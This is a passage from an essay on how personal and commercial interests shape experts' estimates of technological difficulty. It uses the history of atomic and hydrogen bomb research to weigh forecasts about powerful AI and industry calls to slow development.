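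Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call too. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of the new models but would not address Amodei's worry about AI speeding up AI research, which happens before any release.

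President Trump refused, and Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump and Amodei both treated powerful AI as something a country could soon have, and Trump took that as a reason to hurry. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

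Amodei had given the Chinese some grounds for suspicion. He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wanted tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This is the same condition about a lead, applied to countries instead of companies. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead. But if the Chinese government believed this too, it would have little reason to sign an agreement that kept China behind.

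In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) discussed the laws he wanted and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He argued that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and examine their models, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold one back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

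Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted this without arguing for it. Anthropic hopes to show by example that responsible practices are possible and so draw its competitors into a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objected that this strategy also requires Anthropic to race towards superhuman AI, which leads others to race as well. He considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. He accepted that the company has sometimes done the right thing even when this put it at a disadvantage, but said that at other times it has not.

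Amodei and Mowshowitz both expect very powerful AI and favour slowing down, but they differ about how hard it is to make such AI safe. Amodei thinks that good choices can make the risks very small, so a delay of a year or two could be enough to matter. The same delay would achieve much less if the problem is as hard as Mowshowitz believes.

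## When interests and loyalties shape the estimate

If Dario Amodei agreed with Mowshowitz about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, he would find it difficult to justify running Anthropic. He may run the company because he is optimistic about safety, or he may have become optimistic because he runs it. The same uncertainty applies to estimates of how hard a technology is to build. Scientists may call a weapon impossible because they want to continue their research undisturbed, or imminent because they want money, influence or stricter precautions. Their estimates would still match their conduct, but the estimates would result from what they already wanted to do.

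New evidence about the technology should change both researchers' estimates of difficulty and their conduct if the estimates drive the conduct. But if interests drive the estimates, people who want the same outcome should find reasons for it whatever they believe about the technology.

In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston, who measured the weights of atoms at Cambridge, said that releasing atomic energy might well be the greatest achievement of the human race. A newspaper had suggested suppressing research that could lead to it, which he compared to our apelike ancestors grumbling about cooked food. In 1927 the bishop of Ripon proposed, half in jest, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. The physicist Robert Millikan, head of the California Institute of Technology, objected angrily and argued that people could never release dangerous amounts of atomic energy. Badash and colleagues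 think he was worried about public support for science. Aston and Millikan disagreed about whether the energy was obtainable but agreed that research should continue, which suggests that the wish to continue mattered more than the estimate.

Millikan did have data from Aston's measurements, which showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up. These elements make up less than 1% of all matter. But Millikan ignored the energy from fusing light nuclei, which Aston had described in 1922. Also, 1% of the minable crust is still a lot of material. Millikan may have stopped looking once he had the answer he wanted.

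### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford made a famous estimate of difficulty in nuclear physics at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in Rutherford's laboratory with protons from an accelerator, and newspapers had promised an end to manual labour.

According to *The Times* of 12 September, Rutherford said that one of these reactions might release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. He called the method very poor and inefficient. He said people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were "talking moonshine", though he found the subject interesting for what it revealed about atoms. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints the passage.

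Badash and colleagues quote a more careful version, which dismissed as moonshine the claim that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". That version did not rule out using it in the future. A few days later, *Nature* dropped the qualification and told its readers that such hopes were "the merest moonshine".

Rutherford was right about accelerators. In a 1936 lecture he explained that only about one proton in 100 million split a lithium nucleus, and that each split released about 17 million electron volts, a unit of energy used for single particles. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the accelerator supplies about six million times as much energy as the splits release.

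Reporters in America found several scientists who agreed with him, including Isidor Rabi. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure whether anyone would succeed but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had also been hopeful about accelerators that January. Badash and colleagues attribute his optimism partly to the newness of the machines and partly to the ten-million-volt generator MIT was building.

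### Was Rutherford hiding what he thought?

John Jenkin, a historian of science, has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might make atomic energy available. *Advent calendar #23* quotes his view that Rutherford's later negative statements were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a devastating new weapon. If so, Rutherford gave a false estimate as a form of restraint, and anyone who took it as his real opinion would have cause and effect reversed.

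Rutherford thought about the danger. At a public meeting in 1916, he said he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey believed that Rutherford had a real intuition, but Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether it was that or idle chatter.

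The conversation with Hankey supports Jenkin less than it seems to. It took place about two years before James Chadwick discovered the neutron, so it can't have been based on neutron experiments. Talking to Hankey would also have been an odd way to postpone a weapon, since his committee planned for war. However, Rutherford may only have wanted someone in government to keep watch.

Rutherford's private reassurances also count against Jenkin's theory, since he had no public audience to mislead. He wrote to his old friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, that there was no need for alarm, because if atomic disintegration were feasible, it should have happened long ago on such an ancient planet. "I sleep quite soundly at nights," he added. Jenkin could reply that Badash and colleagues group the letter with remarks from around 1919, and that the discovery of the neutron later changed Rutherford's mind.

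Rutherford's public lecture of 1936 is harder to explain away, because a man trying to disguise the route to atomic energy would probably not have described the missing step in public. He said that neutrons were extraordinarily effective at transforming nuclei even at very low speeds, which opened up new possibilities "if only a method could be found" of producing slow neutrons cheaply.

Rutherford had also been saying much the same thing for decades. In 1914 he told the US National Academy of Sciences that the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's new novel did not look at all promising at present, and *The Power of the Atom*, a New Zealand newspaper report from 1923, describes him as doubtful that anyone could tame the atom. A secret policy adopted after the discovery of the neutron can't explain these earlier doubts.

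The evidence that his public estimate was a form of caution is therefore weak. Badash and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that wild speculation irritated him. He probably believed what he said about accelerators, thought neutrons might someday change matters, and disliked the newspaper stories enough to speak more flatly than he needed to.

Rutherford's doubts were convenient for other physicists, whatever his reasons. Graham Farmelo, a biographer of the physicist Paul Dirac, said in an Oxford lecture that nuclear physicists in the 1930s expected no applications in their lifetimes, partly because Rutherford had told them so. He added that they wanted to keep their heads down and avoid entanglements with governments. The optimists had interests too. At Christmas 1931 Winston Churchill told readers of the *Strand Magazine* that scientists were looking for the match to light the nuclear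 bonfire. Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist whom Szilard later approached about secrecy, had drafted the article. Churchill earned large sums from such journalism, and Lindemann was cultivating him as a political ally. Their forecast proved better than Rutherford's, so an interest in a prediction doesn't make it wrong.

### The certainty trough

Rutherford knew more about nuclear experiments than Churchill did and was less confident about where they would lead. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined how close knowledge of a technology affects people's confidence in it. He argued that the pattern is more complicated than the one we might expect, in which the people closest to a technology trust it most and ignorant people fear it.

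MacKenzie's main example was the guidance of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how much guesswork went into them, since nobody had rigorously tested the missiles in wartime conditions. People who relied on the missiles but didn't produce the figures tended to be more certain. People committed to a different weapon doubted the figures most. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, wanted more bombers and made the missiles' supposed inaccuracy a campaign issue. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high, dips in the middle and rises again. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

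The doubts about accuracy were reasonable, but they did not determine what anyone should do, and people also used them to support incompatible policies. Some argued for manned bombers, some for larger warheads, and others for cancelling a new missile and adopting a less aggressive defence policy.

The trough shows only a rough tendency, and its horizontal axis mixes distance from the work with hostility to it. Goldwater, for example, was an outsider who also opposed relying on missiles. The hydrogen bomb fits the trough only partly. Robert Serber and Oppenheimer knew the calculations well and had serious private doubts in October 1949, while Lewis Strauss, who was not a physicist, pressed for a crash programme. But Teller knew the work better than almost anyone and was the weapon's most determined advocate.

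If the trough applies to AI, the people building the systems should be less certain than the investors and officials who depend on their success. Field's survey fits this to some extent, since industry professionals were the group most doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI. However, Jack Clark and Jakub Pachocki both work at leading companies and give short timelines. MacKenzie was also studying whether existing machines worked as well as people claimed, and confidence about something nobody has built may follow a different pattern.

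### Forecasts that attract money

Researchers often need investors before they have anything useful to show. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises about the future create much of the momentum on which science and technology depend, especially before a product reaches the market. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002 to study such promises, gives stem cells and nanotechnology as examples of fields that relied heavily on visionary claims (*About the network*). It adds that early hype often far exceeds the results. Nik Brown describes the same cycle of hype and disappointment in biotechnology.

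A forecast can make itself true. If a problem needs 1,000 person-years of work, 50 people will take 20 years to solve it. But if somebody predicts that it will take five years, and the prediction attracts 150 more researchers, it will take five. Real research doesn't divide up so neatly, but the British report of 1941 worked in a similar way, because its very low estimate of the cost helped to start the programme that built the bomb.

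A successful forecast of rapid AI progress is hard to interpret, because the forecaster may have understood the technology unusually well or may have persuaded enough people to pay for it. Since forecasts can attract investment, people who want restraint also have a reason to be careful about publicising short timelines.

### Doubt as a way to avoid regulation

From the 1950s, tobacco companies defended their profits by insisting that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. Companies later used the same strategy against evidence about acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. Doubt was enough to delay regulation, so they did not need to prove that their products were safe.

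Like the tobacco companies, AI companies could cast doubt on whether their product is dangerous, and also on whether superhuman AI is possible at all. They would have some advantages that the tobacco companies lacked. Nobody can run a decisive test on a machine that does not exist, many of the experts best able to judge the danger work for companies that new rules would restrict, and some of those companies control the search engines and social networks where people read about it.

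Academics have had their own reasons to call superhuman AI distant. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that failed, and in 1973 a critical report by James Lighthill led the British Science Research Council to sharply cut its support for the field. Researchers who lived through such cuts had good reason to discourage talk of thinking machines, whatever they privately expected. That reason weakened once AI funding became plentiful.

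There was little sign of an organised campaign of doubt in 2018. Sceptics mostly argued in academic journals, and most had no obvious ties to industry. Of the 45 projects then pursuing AGI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had expressed scepticism about superhuman AI. Facebook was under pressure over false news and elections, which gave Zuckerberg a reason to make computers look harmless, but it is conjecture that this was his motive.

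The charge is stronger against the White House advisers who declared, after GPT-5 disappointed users in 2025, that the predictions of doom had been refuted. They already opposed strict rules, and one disappointing release is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Yann LeCun's new company will benefit if language models reach a dead end, but the charge is weaker against him because he was already predicting this while he worked for Meta, which was building such models.

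### Alarm as advertising

Critics make the opposite charge against the companies that warn about AI. A company that says its product could overthrow governments is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. It may also hope to avoid regulation by looking responsible, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. Or it may want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the story of a coming superintelligence has little to do with scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power".

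Researchers have reached no consensus, but those in AI Impacts' latest survey also gave fairly short timelines. The survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which makes it a weaker guide to the opinion of the whole field but makes the answers harder to dismiss as company advertising. University researchers also benefit from excitement about AI, though usually much less than someone with shares in OpenAI.

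Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy discussions often treat talk of AGI as a fantasy or a marketing ploy, but that the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Private messages support her account. Altman, in a 2015 email to Musk, and Sutskever, in a 2016 message about becoming less open, both took AGI seriously before OpenAI had a product to advertise. But Altman's email was partly a sales pitch, because he was trying to interest a rich man in a new laboratory.

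By 2026 a reputation for dangerous models was also harming AI companies, delaying OpenAI's research and bringing government restrictions on Anthropic's models. A company that wanted only to impress investors could have found a less damaging way. But investors were also putting money into self-improving AI, so seeming close to something dangerous has commercial value, and companies can profit from warnings they believe.

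Researchers' interests may affect which remedies they recommend more than whether they see a danger. Amodei asked for limits on his own company, Anthropic, which would be strange if he had invented the risk. He also asked for tighter restrictions on selling chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### Do safety advocates need short timelines?

People who campaign for AI safety have an interest in raising alarm too. A disaster expected in three years gets more attention from donors and politicians than one expected in fifty. Safety researchers may also lose friends and professional standing if they conclude the danger is remote, as a company's engineers may if they conclude it is close.

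People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to enter the field, which would produce the same agreement even if nobody adjusted their estimate to suit their job. Field's survey could not rule this out.

Short timelines are also risky for advocates, because a missed date damages their credibility, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this risk by declining to name a date, so saying that they chose a convenient one is a weak criticism of them. However, people can have a stake in how lethal they expect AI to be, as well as in how soon they expect it.

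Personal interest can also make someone slow to accept a danger. Bengio said his wish to feel good about his research had kept him from taking warnings seriously. Similarly, when Hinton changed his mind in 2023, he came to partly regret his life's work.

### How to check for a motivated estimate

A person's interests affect how much their statement should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a technology is near. A company founder who is raising money would say "near" 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were not. Under Bayes's rule, hearing the founder say "near" multiplies the listener's odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose the speaker's career would suffer if the technology were near, and they would say "near" 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if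 it were not. Hearing "near" from this speaker multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

If ten founders judged independently and all said "near", the probability would rise to about 85%. But founders rarely judge independently, since they read the same results and talk to the same investors.

Nobody can measure these percentages in practice, but several kinds of evidence help to separate an honest estimate from a convenient one.

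| Check | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare private statements with public ones | Rutherford's letter to Smithells matches his public doubts | A private letter may also be meant to reassure or persuade |
| Look for estimates that cost the speaker something or go against their hopes | Bethe hoped the hydrogen bomb was impossible but concluded in 1951 that it could be built | A small sacrifice may buy a valuable reputation |
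| Use forecasts recorded before the decision | Reports to German officials in 1942 are better evidence than the physicists' later account of what they had believed | A forecast may attract the money that makes it come true |
| Find agreement between people who want opposite things | Oppenheimer's committee and Strauss both gave the hydrogen bomb better than even odds | Both sides may rely on the same faulty calculations |

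It matters whether a forecast came before or after the forecaster had a stake in it. Shane Legg forecast human-level AI in a 2011 interview, three years before Google bought DeepMind and made such forecasts look profitable. But he had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so we can't tell from the interview whether his forecast led him to start the company. A statement from before 2010 would be better evidence.

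An experiment could test for bias more directly. The experimenter would randomly assign some engineers to projects that would continue if a technology proved dangerous and others to projects that would close, then ask all of them to judge the same evidence. If the two groups' estimates differed, that would show that their stake in the answer had changed their estimates.

Agreement between opponents is probably the most useful check on estimates in AI, because so many of the experts have something to gain. LeCun thinks the fear of superhuman AI is misplaced, yet his own timeline is not especially long. His estimate can't have come from a wish to frighten people, though he did have his own research programme to promote. But people without a shared motive can still make the same mistake, as Oppenheimer's committee and Strauss did when they overestimated the chance that the 1949 hydrogen bomb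 design would work.
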